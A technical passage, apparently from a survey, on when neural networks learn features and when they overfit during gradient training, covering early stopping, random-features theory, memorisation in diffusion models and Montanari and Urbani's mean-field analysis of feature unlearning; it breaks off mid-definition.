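The model learns the first feature almost at once and then fits noise along it, which raises the total error between t = 1 and t = 3.5. Meanwhile it slowly learns the second feature, and by t = 40.7 this has reduced the error by more than the noise has increased it. Stopping at the first minimum gives an error of 3.06 instead of 2.40.

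The bump appears only when the noise is large. If σ²/n is below about 0.7 in this example, the error from the second feature always falls faster than the error from the first one rises, and the total error has a single minimum.

Changing the step sizes also removes the bump. If the second feature's step size is 44 times larger, the network learns both features at the same speed and their errors reach their minima together at t = 0.92. The total error is then 1.80, which is 25% lower than the best error with equal step sizes. In practice the variances and coefficients are unknown, so Heckel and Yilmaz suggest tuning the step sizes like any other hyperparameter.

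In a two-layer network, the two layers can play the part of the two features. Heckel and Yilmaz prove an upper bound on the test error of a very wide rectifier network with both layers trained. Its kernel is

ν₂² K₁ + ν₁² K₂

where ν₁ and ν₂ are the initial sizes of the first-layer and second-layer weights, K₁ is the kernel for training the first layer and K₂ the kernel for training the second. The bound combines a part that shrinks along every mode of this kernel with a part that grows, so the initial sizes and step sizes of the layers determine whether it has one minimum or two. An upper bound cannot show that the error itself has two minima, so they also ran experiments.

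Heckel and Yilmaz trained two-layer networks on noiseless data from a linear model whose input variances fell off geometrically. When both layers had the same initial weight sizes and step sizes, the second layer dominated the large eigenvalues and learned first, and the test error fell, rose and fell again. Using a smaller step size for the second layer or smaller initial weights in the first removed the rise and lowered the minimum test error. A similar remedy worked in a five-layer convolutional network trained on photographs with 20% label noise. In that network, they also measured the systematic part of the error, which should shrink as a model becomes larger. It grew during part of the training, which contradicts the conjecture that longer training acts like a larger model.

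For random-features networks, Bodin and Macris calculate the whole curve. Their target is linear, with signal variance 1, and n, d and m are large and in fixed proportion. Under Gaussian equivalence, the test error at time t is

1 + σ² − 2μ g(t) + μ² h(t) + ν² l(t)

Here g(t) is the overlap between the target and the linear function the network has learned, h(t) is the squared length of that linear function before it is multiplied by μ, and l(t) is the average squared second-layer weight. The sum 1 − 2μg + μ²h is the squared distance between the target and the learned linear function. The last term, ν²l, is the error that the noise-like part of the activations adds, and it grows with the weights.

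All three quantities are integrals over the eigenvalues of the activations. For example,

l(t) = ∫ [ρ₀(λ) e^(−2λt) + ρ₁(λ) ((1 − e^(−λt))/λ)²] dλ

where ρ₀ is proportional to the variance of the initial weights, and ρ₁ depends on the labels. The first part is the fading influence of the initial weights, and the second is the growth of the learned ones. Bodin and Macris obtain the densities by solving a system of algebraic equations. Their derivation assumes that the relevant averages settle to fixed values in the limit and that Gaussian equivalence applies, so it is not a full proof, but it agrees with their simulations.

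The formula predicts that early stopping helps a network with m = n when n/d = 3 and the noise variance is 0.16. The test error has a minimum between t = 1 and t = 10, before the large peak at m = n develops. These times are in summed-loss units, so one unit equals n units of mean-loss time. In networks much wider than n, the test error can instead fall in two steps separated by a long plateau, and the second step comes long after the training error has stopped changing visibly.

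A true second descent appears for m/d = 6 and n/d = 3 if the initial second-layer weights are large, the noise variance is 0.25 and the ridge penalty is small. The test error then has a long bump, and the second fall comes so much later than the first that the curve has to be plotted on a logarithmic time axis. So, depending on the settings, two-layer networks can have a second descent even when the first layer does not train at all.

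### Guarantees for networks that stop early

A training method is consistent if its test error approaches the lowest possible value as n grows. For shallow networks in or near the lazy regime, several theorems show that gradient descent with early stopping is consistent, or that it learns as fast as any method can.

In *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, Ji, Li and Telgarsky study binary classification with the logistic loss, training only the first layer of a ReLU network. The inputs must be bounded, but the labels can be noisy and their probabilities can depend on the input in any way. As the sample size, width and training time grow together, the logistic loss approaches its minimum over all functions, and the network's predicted probabilities approach the true ones.

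To bring the excess loss down to order ε, their theorem uses about 1/ε² samples and a number of steps proportional to 1/ε. The width is about 1/ε⁸ if one knows how far the weights should move from their starting point, and about 1/ε^(13.3) if one does not. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, these widths are a hundred million and about twenty trillion neurons. Ji and colleagues need far fewer neurons when the labels are nearly noise-free and a simple rule predicts them.

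They do not prove that training must stop early. Their bound becomes useless if training runs without limit, but this is partly because the linear approximation fails far from the initial weights. They do prove a negative result for one-dimensional inputs with noisy labels. If a classifier fits every training label and does not change its prediction between neighbouring training points with the same label, its classification error stays a constant amount above the minimum, however many samples it has.

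To see why, suppose 10% of the labels are flipped at random. In about 1% of neighbouring pairs, both labels are flipped, and the classifier predicts the wrong label everywhere between the two points. Its error there is 90% instead of 10%, so the excess error is at least 0.8 percentage points at any sample size. This argument need not apply in higher dimensions, and some interpolating methods do get better as the dimension grows.

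For regression, Kuzborskij and Szepesvári (2021), in *Nonparametric Regression with Shallow Overparameterized Neural Networks Trained by GD*, consider targets with a limited slope, that is, functions whose value changes by at most a constant times the distance between inputs. No method can guarantee an excess test error that falls faster than n^(−2/(2+d)) for all such targets. Without label noise, a wide network trained for long enough achieves this rate, and stopping early is unnecessary. With noise, it achieves the rate if training stops after about

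n^(1/(2(r+1)))

steps of size one. The exponent r is the one that described power-law targets above, so a larger r means that the target depends more on the modes that the network learns quickly. The proof needs r to be greater than 1/2, so the number of steps is never more than about the cube root of n.

Comparing the two terms in Kuzborskij and Szepesvári's bound shows that the full rate requires r to be at least 1/2 + 3/d. For d = 10 and r = 0.8, training should stop after about 13 steps with 10,000 samples. The stopping rule does not depend on the noise variance or the eigenvalues, but it requires r, which is usually unknown, so they suggest using a validation set instead. The rate is slow in high dimensions. With d = 10, halving the excess error takes 64 times as many samples.

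A theorem by Kohler and Krzyżak shows why stopping matters here. If the training error of an overparameterised network falls well below 1/n, then for every large n there is a data distribution with noise variance 1/4 on which the network's excess test error stays above a constant. The inputs in this worst case are discrete, so a new input can be identical to a training input, and an interpolating network then returns the noisy label it memorised. The theorem does not cover inputs that vary continuously.

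Yang and Li (2024), in *Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression*, obtain a faster rate for smoother targets, those that the neural tangent kernel can represent with weights of bounded length. They train the first layer of a two-layer rectifier network and stop by the rule of Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu, which compares a noise estimate with 1/t. The network reaches the same error rate as kernel regression stopped by the same rule, and this holds for any continuous input distribution on a bounded region. If the eigenvalues of the kernel fall as i^(−a), the stopping time is of order n^(a/(1+a)) and the excess error is of order n^(−a/(1+a)), as in the power-law formulas for r = 1/2.

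For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in ten dimensions, a is 1.1, so the stopping time grows roughly as the square root of n and the error falls roughly as one over the square root of n. Yang and Li's theorem requires a width of order n^(12.5a/(1+a)) · d^(5/2), which for 1,000 samples in this example is about 10²² neurons, ignoring constants. Earlier theorems required widths of about n²⁴. These guarantees therefore cover only extremely wide networks, and networks of ordinary width may behave differently.

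Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2024), in *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, drop the requirement that the kernel can represent the target. They prove that a sufficiently wide network trained on enough samples has a small excess test error at a suitable time, for any bounded target and inputs spread evenly over a sphere. If the target depends almost entirely on the d strongest modes, that time is of order d and does not depend on n.

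They also state that the network has fit its noisy training labels by then, which would mean that overfitting does no harm. That claim conflicts with their requirement that n be much larger than d. At least half of the eigenvalues of K/n are at most 1/n, so after a time of order d a lazy network has fit hardly any of the noise in the corresponding modes. The good test error at that time is better explained by early stopping.

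### Denoising, where memorisation starts at a time proportional to n

If noise is mostly in modes with eigenvalues of order 1/n, more data should delay overfitting in proportion to n without delaying learning. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin et al., 2025) reports this in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. These models are trained by regression, where the input is an image with random noise added and the label is that noise.

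These models overfit the particular set of training images. They don't overfit the noise in the labels, because training repeatedly draws new noise for the same images. The predictor that minimizes the training loss on a finite set of images steers every noisy input towards one of those images, so a model that reaches it can only reproduce its training data.

Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets, a type of convolutional network, with 4 million weights on 128 to 32,768 greyscale face images of 32 × 32 pixels. They counted a generated image as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

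Image quality reached its best level after about 100,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent, regardless of the number of training images, n. Memorisation began after about 300n steps. With more than about 330 images, there is therefore a period in which the model generates good new images and copies none, and this period gets longer as n grows. The test error on the denoising task also began to rise at a time proportional to n, somewhat before the first copies appeared. With 32,768 images, the test error was still close to the training error after 11 million steps.

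The time to memorise was still proportional to n when Bonnaire and colleagues trained on the full dataset at every step. In that setting, every model has seen each of its images equally often after a given number of steps, so seeing each image less often doesn't fully explain why models memorise larger datasets later.

They explain the result with a random-features network that learns to denoise Gaussian data. In a network much wider than n, the eigenvalues that matter form two separate groups. The d largest carry what all samples have in common, and their size does not depend on n. About n smaller ones carry the details of individual samples. The time to learn a mode is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue, so the modes with smaller eigenvalues take longer, a time proportional to n. While the network learns the first group, training and test error fall together. When it learns the second,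 training error keeps falling but test error rises.

Model size affected the U-Nets differently than in this theory. In U-Nets with 1 to 16 million weights, the time to learn and the time to memorise were both inversely proportional to layer width, so the number of images at which the two times coincide hardly changed with width. In the theory, the time to memorise depends mainly on n once the network is very wide.

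The protection that extra width gives a regression network against label noise does not extend to denoising models. Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, prove that at low levels of added noise, a denoising model of any architecture cannot have both a small training error and a small test error unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension of the data.

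They also compare the two tasks in random-features networks trained to convergence. In regression, the test error peaks near m = n and falls again as the network gets wider. In denoising, it falls, rises and then levels off at a high value. They can calculate why for linear features. Once the network has at least d features, its converged solution depends only on the covariance of the training samples and the level of added noise, so adding neurons doesn't change it. When there are fewer samples than dimensions, the error of this solution scales as the inverse square of the variance of the added noise. Farghly and colleagues list early stopping among the mechanisms that keep diffusion models from reaching this solution in practice.

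## Two-layer networks that learn features first and overfit later

Unlike a lazy network, a two-layer network whose second-layer weights start small can learn the direction the target depends on. Montanari and Urbani found that such a network learns this direction early, while training and test error are still almost equal, and fits the label noise much later. The delay gets longer as the network and the dataset grow together.

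### The setting

Each input has d independent coordinates with a standard normal distribution. The label depends on one projection of the input:

y = φ(u·x) + ε

Here u is an unknown unit vector, φ is a nonlinear function, and the noise ε is normal with variance σ². The network is the one from the first section, with first-layer weight vectors of length one and second-layer weights that all start at a₀. Gradient flow trains both layers on the full dataset. With mean-field initialisation, a₀ does not depend on m.

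The activation enters the theory only through its covariance function h(q), the average of ψ(z₁)ψ(z₂) over two standard normal variables with correlation q. The main example below has

h(q) = 0.9q + q³/6

The activation ψ(z) = 0.449z + z³/6 has this covariance function. The variance of a neuron's output is h(1) = 1.067, of which the linear part of the activation contributes 0.9 and the nonlinear part 0.167. The target uses the same function, φ = ψ, so a network whose neurons all point along u with a_i = 1 reproduces the target exactly.

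Montanari and Urbani define error as half the average squared error, and the values below do the same. The lowest possible test error is therefore σ²/2. With σ = 0.3 this is 0.045, and always predicting zero gives a test error of 0.578. Times t are also in their units, and one unit equals n/d units of mean-loss time.

### Six functions in place of md weights

Montanari and Urbani use dynamical mean-field theory, a method from the physics of disordered materials. It describes the network by a few averages instead of by its individual weights. With one target direction and equal starting values a₀, six functions are enough:

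- the second-layer weight a(t), which stays the same for all neurons
- the alignment v(t) = w_i·u between a neuron and the target direction
- the inner product of a neuron's weight vectors at two different times
- the same inner product for two different neurons
- two response functions, which measure how a small push on one neuron at one time changes that neuron, or another one, later

As n and d go to infinity with n/d fixed, these functions stop depending on the particular dataset and solve a closed set of equations. The equations contain integrals over all earlier times because training reuses the same samples at every step, which makes the current weights depend on the noise in those samples.

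For a real network, solving the equations requires averages over random functions that have no simple formula. Montanari and Urbani therefore change the model. They replace the fitting error on each sample, y_i − f(x_i), which is a random function of the weights, with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. The training loss is still a complicated surface with many near-minima, but the equations become explicit. Montanari's lecture slides, *Dynamical phenomena in nonlinear learning* (2025), also include a theorem he proved with Celentano and Cheng in 2021. It shows that the more complicated equations hold for the original model over any fixed length of time, if the loss is smooth enough.

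Montanari and Urbani first take n and d to infinity, then let the width m grow, with α fixed. To find the behaviour at large m, they guess how each function scales with m over a given range of times, check that the guess solves the equations to leading order, and compare it with numerical solutions for increasing widths, up to 16,384 neurons in some cases.

### The weight needed to fit noise

Suppose that the labels are pure noise. A network that interpolates has f(x_i) = ε_i for every sample, so the average of ε_i f(x_i) is about σ². By the definition of the network, this average is also

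(1/m) Σ_j a_j · [(1/n) Σ_i ε_i ψ(w_j·x_i)]

The bracket measures how well the output of neuron j matches the noise. For a linear neuron, the best choice of direction gives the length of the vector (1/n) Σ ε_i x_i, which is about σ√(d/n). If the slope of the activation is never more than L, the best match is at most about L times as large. The average size of the second-layer weights must therefore be at least

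σ√(n/d) / L = σ√(αm) / L

Montanari and Urbani take this bound from a 1996 theorem by Peter Bartlett. The bound limits the network's Gaussian complexity, which is its best average match with random labels of unit variance. The first form of the bound does not depend on the number of neurons, so a wider network with the same average weight cannot fit more noise. With more samples per dimension, however, fitting noise requires larger weights.

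To find the weight that gradient flow actually needs, Montanari and Urbani kept the second layer fixed and trained only the first on pure noise. They used the covariance function 0.3q + q²/2. Dividing each threshold by √(n/d) shows how closely it follows the bound:

| α = n/(md) | Smallest weight that fits noise with σ = 1, divided by √m | The same weight, divided by √(n/d) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.262 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
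| 0.605 | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| 0.835 | 1.43 | 1.56 |

They also fixed all the second-layer weights at 1 and made the network very wide without changing n/d. The network could then fit noise only if n/d was below about 1.18, which corresponds to a value of 0.92 in the last column. The required weight is therefore between 0.9 and 1.6 times σ√(n/d) over the whole range. Fitting takes very long when the weight is just above the required value, and the time grows roughly as the inverse square of the distance from that value.

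### How the weight grows on pure noise

If a₀ is of order 1, the second-layer weights have to grow to order √m before the network can interpolate. Each of them follows

da_j/dt = α · (1/n) Σ_i r_i ψ(w_j·x_i)

where r_i = ε_i − f(x_i) is the residual. Multiplying by a_j and averaging over the neurons gives half the rate of change of the average squared weight on the left. On the right it gives

α · [(1/n) Σ ε_i f(x_i) − (1/n) Σ f(x_i)²]

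The first term is at most the typical weight times Lσ√(d/n), and the second only reduces the total. The typical weight therefore grows no faster than αLσ√(d/n), or Lσ√(α/m), so reaching σ√(αm)/L takes a time of at least about m/L². The noise level σ cancels because stronger noise requires larger weights but also makes them grow faster.

The mean-field equations show that the actual growth is of this order. For times of order 1, the first-layer weights shift slightly until the neurons' linear contributions cancel, and the network outputs almost zero. The push of the noise on each neuron is proportional to 1/√m, so a neuron needs a time of order √m to turn by a large angle. By then its output matches the noise a little better, and its second-layer weight has changed by an amount of order 1, but the training error is still σ²/2. After that,

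a(t) ≈ A t/√m, with A = σ√α · |E|

The constant E is the energy that gradient descent reaches in a spin glass, a model of a disordered magnet with the same equations as a single neuron here. If the nonlinear part of h is c²q^k, then |E| = 2c√((k − 1)/k), which is 2/3 for q³/6. With σ = 0.6 and α = 0.3, A is about 0.22, so a network of 1,024 neurons would have a second-layer weight of about 7 at t = m. The training error falls appreciably only at times of order m, and it then goes to zero.

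Over such long times, only the ratio γ = a/√m changes slowly. The first-layer weights adjust so quickly that they stay close to where they would be if γ were fixed at its current value. Montanari and Urbani tested this by plotting the training error against γ while both layers trained. As m increased, the curves approached the errors they had found with the second layer fixed at each value of γ. The second-layer weight a therefore grows only until it is just large enough for the network to interpolate, so of the many networks that fit the data, gradient flow ends near one with the smallest possible second layer. The two curves agree closely in numerical experiments, but whether they coincide exactly is an open problem.

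### The first stage: learning the direction

With a signal in the labels, learning begins at once. For times of order 1, the noise has no effect on the weights in a very wide network, because there are many samples per dimension and the second-layer weights are small. Training and test error are equal. For φ = ψ, the weights follow two equations:

dv/dt = αa(1 − v²)(h′(v) − a·v·h′(v²))

da/dt = α(h(v) − a·h(v²))

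and the test error is

½[σ² + h(1) − 2a·h(v) + a²h(v²)]

The alignment v starts at zero, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to u. It begins to grow at a speed of αa₀h′(0), so learning needs the linear part of the target. For general φ, the condition is that the average of zφ(z) over a standard normal variable z must not be zero. Solving the equations for the main example from a₀ = 1 gives:

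| αt | Alignment v | Second-layer weight a | Training and test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.578 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.17 | 0.141 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 0.062 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 0.045 |

With α = 0.3, the network has removed about 97% of the excess error by t = 6.7. The rest falls slowly because the pull towards u weakens as the network's output approaches the target. Late in this stage, 1 − v shrinks in proportion to 1/t and the excess error in proportion to 1/t².

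### The second stage: a long plateau

A network of finite width drifts slowly away from this solution. Montanari and Urbani calculated the first correction for large m and found that it grows linearly with time:

a(t) ≈ a_mf(t) + a*·t/m

Here a_mf(t) is the solution of the two equations above and a* is a positive constant. The alignment changes at the same time by v*·t/m, with

v* = −(h(1)/h′(1))·a*

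In the main example, the alignment falls by 0.76 for each unit the second-layer weight rises. At this ratio, the two terms in the equation for da/dt still cancel, so the first-stage equation for a does not push the weight back to 1.

Between the end of learning and times of order m, the training error decreases slowly, while the test error stays nearly constant and may move slightly up or down. The gap between the two grows but remains small, because the second-layer weights are still far below √m.

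Montanari and Urbani place the best stopping point at the end of the first stage. They don't give a formula for it, but their expansion suggests one. The remaining shortfall in alignment shrinks as 1/t and the drift grows as t/m, so the two are equal at a time of order √m. The excess error is then only of order 1/m, so in a wide network, stopping at several times the best time, or at a fraction of it, adds little test error. This estimate assumes that the linear drift continues until a time of order √m, which their calculation does not prove.

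### The third stage: overfitting and feature unlearning

When t is of order m, the drift is no longer a small correction. The second-layer weight grows to order √m, the training error falls below σ²/2 and goes to zero, the test error rises, and the alignment falls to order 1/√m. Montanari and Urbani call this loss of the learned direction "feature unlearning."

The growth of the second layer explains the loss. If every neuron still pointed along u when the second-layer weight was a, the network would output a times the target. The average over many neurons can match the linear part of the target only if the alignment v falls to about 1/a, and in the numerical solutions a·v does stay close to 1 in this stage. The part of the output that follows the target's cubic term is proportional to a·v³, which falls to about 1/a², so the network loses the nonlinear part of what it had learned.

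If a·v is exactly 1, the error formula from the first stage gives the following values in the main example:

| Second-layer weight a | Alignment v | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.045 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.092 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.122 |
| Very large, but far below √m | near 0 | 0.128 |

Once a is comparable with √m, the neurons' random output adds a term to the test error. In the numerical solutions for σ = 0.6, the ratio a/√m stays below 0.8 to the end, so the final test error is between 0.26 and 0.32, compared with a minimum possible error of 0.18. Montanari and Urbani describe the final network as no better than a kernel method with features chosen independently of the data.

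In a very wide network, the loss of alignment can therefore cause most of the rise before a reaches order √m. Montanari and Urbani's numerical solutions indicate that a reaches any small fixed fraction of √m at a time proportional to m, but they cover too narrow a range of widths to determine how quickly the rest of the transition happens.

Whether a network unlearns features depends on the data and the network's initial weights. In *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026) studied infinitely wide networks trained on large batches, where the first layer adjusts quickly and the second slowly. They found that a strong leading nonlinear term in the data induces unlearning, while larger initial second-layer weights mitigate it.

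### Starting with large second-layer weights

With a lazy initialisation, a₀ = γ₀√m, where γ₀ does not depend on m. The lazy network in the previous section has γ₀ = 1. Its second layer is already large enough, or nearly large enough, to fit noise when training begins.

The network learns the best linear approximation to the target in a time of order 1/m, while the first-layer weights barely move. Training and test error are still equal. The network cannot learn more with almost fixed features because even a quadratic function of d inputs has about d²/2 coefficients, while the number of training samples n is only proportional to d in this limit.

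For times of order 1, the first-layer weights move a long way, but perpendicular to u. These movements fit the noise, so the training error falls, but the test error hardly changes. In a very wide network it stays at

½[σ² + N_φ + γ₀²·N_ψ]

N_φ is the variance of the target that remains after the best linear fit, and N_ψ = h(1) − h′(0) is the variance of the nonlinear part of a neuron's output. The last term is error that the network adds because the nonlinear outputs of its randomly directed neurons do not cancel completely. With weights of order √m, what remains has variance γ₀²·N_ψ.

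In the main example, N_φ and N_ψ are both 1/6. With σ² = 0.09, the formula gives

½(0.09 + 0.1667 + 0.1667γ₀²) ≈ 0.128 + 0.083γ₀²

Even with a tiny γ₀, the lazy plateau is therefore almost three times the lowest possible error of 0.045. A wide network with mean-field initialisation approaches that minimum before it overfits. At γ₀ = 1 the plateau is 0.212, and at γ₀ = 2 it is 0.462, not much better than the 0.578 from always predicting zero.

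The later behavior depends on the interpolation threshold, the smallest value of γ that lets gradient flow fit every label. The part of the target that the network cannot learn acts as additional noise, so the threshold is the same as for pure noise with variance σ² + N_φ. In the main example, this raises the standard deviation of the noise from 0.3 to 0.51 and makes the threshold 1.7 times as high as for the label noise alone.

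If γ₀ is above the threshold, the network interpolates in a time of order 1 and training effectively ends. If γ₀ is below it, the training error first settles at a positive value. The second-layer weights then grow over times of order m until γ reaches the threshold, and the test error rises to about the value given by the plateau formula with γ₀ replaced by the threshold.

The formula also gives an estimate of the damage from feature unlearning. Rescaling the numerical limit of 0.8 from σ = 0.6 to σ = 0.3 gives a threshold below 0.56. In the main example, a network that starts with small weights and trains until it interpolates should therefore finish with a test error between 0.128 and 0.154. This is about three times the lowest possible error, but below the 0.212 of a lazy network that starts at γ₀ = 1, because the second layer of the network that starts small grows only as large as needed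 to fit the data.

Widening a lazy network can raise its test error. Montanari and Urbani computed the final test error for γ₀ above the threshold at many widths. When the activation had a quadratic part, the error fell with width and then rose towards its infinite-width value, with a gap that shrank roughly as 1/√m. At finite width, the neurons have a small alignment with u, of order 1/√m, which seems to let the network learn some of the quadratic part of the target. When the activation had no quadratic part, the error typically fell steadily with width.

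### Simulations

Montanari and Urbani tested their equations by simulating gradient descent in the Gaussian version of the model, on pure noise, with 4 neurons, 100 dimensions and 150 samples. The average over 10,000 random draws agreed well with the equations.

To test the Gaussian approximation, they trained two-layer networks with stochastic gradient descent. The main test with a signal used the example above with σ = 0.3, d = 200 and n/(md) = 0.3, so a network with m neurons had 60m training samples. Montanari shows results for widths from 32 to 512 neurons, or 1,920 to 30,720 samples, which is about 10 to 154 samples per dimension. The calculated curves for the second-layer weights, training error and test error match these networks well, even though the theory assumes gradient flow and Gaussian fitting errors.

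In a real network trained on pure noise with σ = 0.6, the second-layer weight a stayed roughly constant until a time that increased with the width m, then grew as the training error fell. When Montanari and Urbani plotted a/√m against t/m, the curves for different widths nearly coincided, as the theory predicts.

The simulations agree with the theory better than the order of limits would suggest, since the theory lets d go to infinity before m, but the two widest networks had more neurons than input dimensions. But the inputs were Gaussian and the target depended on a single direction, so the simulations do not test the theory on realistic data. For targets that depend on two or more directions, learning can take a time that grows with the logarithm of d, which this order of limits does not cover. Montanari and Urbani expect the same qualitative behaviour in that case but did not analyse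 it.

### What is proved

Two results hold for the original network, without the Gaussian approximation. The first is that overfitting cannot start too early if φ and ψ have bounded slopes and the first-layer weights are initialized independently of the data.

First, the speed of each second-layer weight is α times the average product of the residuals and the neuron's outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most α times the square root of the average squared residual, times the square root of the neuron's average squared output. The residuals cannot grow on average, because gradient flow never increases the training error, and the outputs are bounded with high probability. Every second-layer weight therefore satisfies

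|a_i(t)| ≤ a₀ + a₁t

where a₁ does not depend on m, n or d.

Second, if ψ is also bounded, the complexity argument applies to all networks with weights of this size at once. It gives

test error − training error ≤ C(a₀ + a₁t)²/√m

The gap therefore stays small while t is well below m^(1/4).

In the mean-field calculation, overfitting starts much later, at a time proportional to m. With 10,000 neurons, the theorem covers times well below 10, while the calculation gives a time of order 10,000. Part of the difference comes from the first step, which allows the weights to grow at a constant speed, although the calculated drift is only of order 1/m per unit of time early on. The second step adds to the difference because its bound on the squared error becomes useless when the weights reach m^(1/4), well before the √m needed to fit the noise.

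The second result confirms the first stage. If φ and ψ are bounded and smooth enough, the weights and test error of a real network stay close to those given by the two equations for a and v up to a time of order (log m)^(1/3). The difference is of order 1/√m + 1/√d, apart from a factor that grows more slowly than any power of m. Because (log m)^(1/3) grows so slowly, the result covers only the beginning of training, even in very large networks.

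Neither theorem shows that the test error eventually rises or that the network loses the learned direction. The evidence for both claims comes from the Gaussian equations, their numerical solutions and the simulations. The linear drift of order t/m comes from an expansion valid for times of order 1, which Montanari and Urbani extrapolate to times of order m.

### More samples and more neurons

With α fixed, learning takes a time of order 1 and overfitting starts at a time of order m. Doubling both the width and the number of samples therefore doubles the ratio of the overfitting time to the learning time. In this sense larger networks overfit later, contrary to the intuition that more weights make it easier to fit noise.

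In mean-loss time, the learning stage takes of order n/d and overfitting starts at a time of order m·n/d. At α = 0.3, a network with 100 neurons has 30 samples per dimension, so these times are of order 30 and 3,000. A network with 1,000 neurons has 300 samples per dimension, and the times are of order 300 and 300,000. Learning is slower in the wider network only because the factor 1/m in the network's output makes each neuron's gradient smaller. Increasing the step size in proportion to m removes this slowdown. Learning then takes about the same time at every width, and overfitting starts at a time of order n/d.

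In rescaled time, the delay depends on the data. In Montanari and Urbani's calculation with all second-layer weights fixed at 1 and n/d fixed below 1.18, the time to fit pure noise was proportional to m in their units. In rescaled time it does not depend on the width, so making the network wider without adding data did not lengthen the delay. Similarly, the version of the first theorem in Montanari's lecture bounds the gap between test and training error in rescaled time by a constant times (a₀ + a₁t)²√(d/n), which does not depend on the width.

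*A scenario for learning in overparametrized neural networks* (2025), a summary by Urbani's institute, IPhT, reports that the separation between feature learning and overfitting is larger for bigger models if the dataset grows with the model. The published abstract of Montanari and Urbani states both conditions, a large width m and a large number of samples per dimension n/d.

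## Whether learning and overfitting separate in other two-layer models

In Montanari and Urbani's theory, a wide network overfits late because its second-layer weights start small and grow slowly. The target is also simple, since it depends on a single direction. In other two-layer models, a network can overfit while it is still learning, or lose features it has learned without overfitting.

### Quadratic networks, which learn and overfit together

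Martin and colleagues analyse a network with a quadratic activation:

f(x) = (1/m) Σ [(w_i·x)² − ‖w_i‖²] / √d

Subtracting ‖w_i‖² gives every neuron an average output of zero. The second layer is fixed, so only the vectors w_i are trained. The labels come from a second network of the same form, with m* neurons, plus normal noise of variance σ². The widths m and m* grow in proportion to d, and n grows in proportion to d², so the number of samples per weight, n/(md), stays fixed. It also stays fixed for Montanari and Urbani, but they let the width grow after n and d, while here all three grow together.

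The output depends on the weights only through the d × d matrix Z = (1/m) Σ w_i w_iᵀ. Learning the target means recovering its matrix Z*. Let D be the sum of the squared entries of Z − Z*, divided by d. The excess test error is exactly 2D. Martin and colleagues measure overfitting during training by the gap

δ = D(∞) − min over t of D(t)

which is half the difference between the final test error and the lowest one along the path.

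In the simulations, a network with 40 neurons learned a 30-neuron target in 100 dimensions, with a small weight penalty and noise variances of 0.25 and 0.5. This noise was weak compared with the signal, which contributes about 8.7 to the variance of a label. With few samples, the test error rose only slightly after its minimum. The gap δ grew with the number of samples n. It was present even without label noise, and noise widened it. A stronger penalty reduced overfitting but did not remove it.

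An equation for late training explains why the two processes overlap. Let W be the d × m matrix with columns w_i/√m, so that WWᵀ = Z. Martin and colleagues assume that the network eventually forgets the early part of its training, and obtain

dW/dt = 2r (Z* + √ζ·G − WWᵀ) W − 2κW

Here r is a positive constant, κ is the weight penalty and G is a random symmetric matrix whose entries have variance of about 1/d. The network therefore learns a noisy copy of Z*. In the notation used here, the noise strength is

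ζ = (final test error) · d² / (4n)

The test error includes the network's remaining error as well as the label noise, so ζ can be positive even when the labels are clean. Martin and colleagues have not proved that the effect of early training fades, but the final errors computed from this equation closely match their simulations.

The eigenvalues of Z* and of the noise matrix √ζ·G determine how fast the network learns each direction, and they keep the same order of magnitude as d grows. In the simulated target, the nonzero eigenvalues of Z* lie between about 0.7 and 8. With 3,000 samples and σ² = 0.5, the eigenvalues of the noise matrix reach at least 1.3. The strongest noise directions are therefore comparable in size to the weakest target directions, so the network fits both at similar speeds. No part of training is delayed by a time that grows with the size of the network.

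When the noise is strong enough, the final test error falls as the sample size n grows, then rises to a peak, then falls again. The peak is near the interpolation threshold, the largest n at which the network can still fit every label. This double descent occurs as the sample size changes, whereas the second fall in random-features networks happens during a single training run. The late-training equation reproduces the final errors, including the peak, but it does not give the minimum test error along the training path, so the evidence for the gap δ comes from simulations alone.

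### Which assumption removes the delay

Martin and colleagues attribute the difference from Montanari and Urbani mainly to the activation. Montanari and Urbani's target has a linear part, which pulls the neurons towards the right direction from the start of training, while a centred quadratic has no linear part. Martin and colleagues also point to the number of directions in the target and the order of the limits. They did not vary these assumptions one at a time, so their ranking is a judgement.

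Two simple calculations suggest that whether learning and overfitting separate depends heavily on the number of target directions. The first compares the number of samples with the number of unknowns in the target. A target with one direction has d unknown coefficients, so Montanari and Urbani's network has n/d = αm samples per unknown, which grows with the width m. The quadratic target has about md unknowns, so the number of samples per unknown stays constant as the width grows. The number of samples needed to learn the target therefore grows at the same rate as the number of noisy samples the network can fit.

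The second concerns the size of the weights. Rescaling the vectors w_i to length one puts the quadratic network in the usual form (1/m) Σ a_i ψ(w_i·x), with a_i = ‖w_i‖²/√d. In the simulations the starting weights have ‖w_i‖² ≈ d, so a_i starts at about √d, which is of order √m. Montanari and Urbani's network reaches that size only at the end of its slow growth. The target network also has weights of this size, so a student that started smaller would have to grow to the same size to learn the target, and it would then be large enough to fit noise as well.

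If this explanation is right, a quadratic network that learns a target with only a few directions might still overfit late. Martin and colleagues do not settle this case. They expect that learning such a target takes only about d samples, and they conjecture that their equations do not apply there.

### Losing the learned direction without overfitting

Reusing samples makes overfitting possible, so training on a fresh batch at every step shows whether features can disappear for another reason. Imai and colleagues train Montanari and Urbani's network this way. The batch size is proportional to d, every second-layer weight starts at the same value ā > 0, and the width goes to infinity after n and d. Training time τ is the step size times the number of steps, divided by m.

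The analysis expands the activation and the target in Hermite polynomials, the first three of which are H₁ = z, H₂ = z² − 1 and H₃ = z³ − 3z. Let c_k be the activation's coefficients and b_k the target's, and define

S(R) = Σ k! b_k c_k R^k and T(R) = Σ k! c_k² R^(2k)

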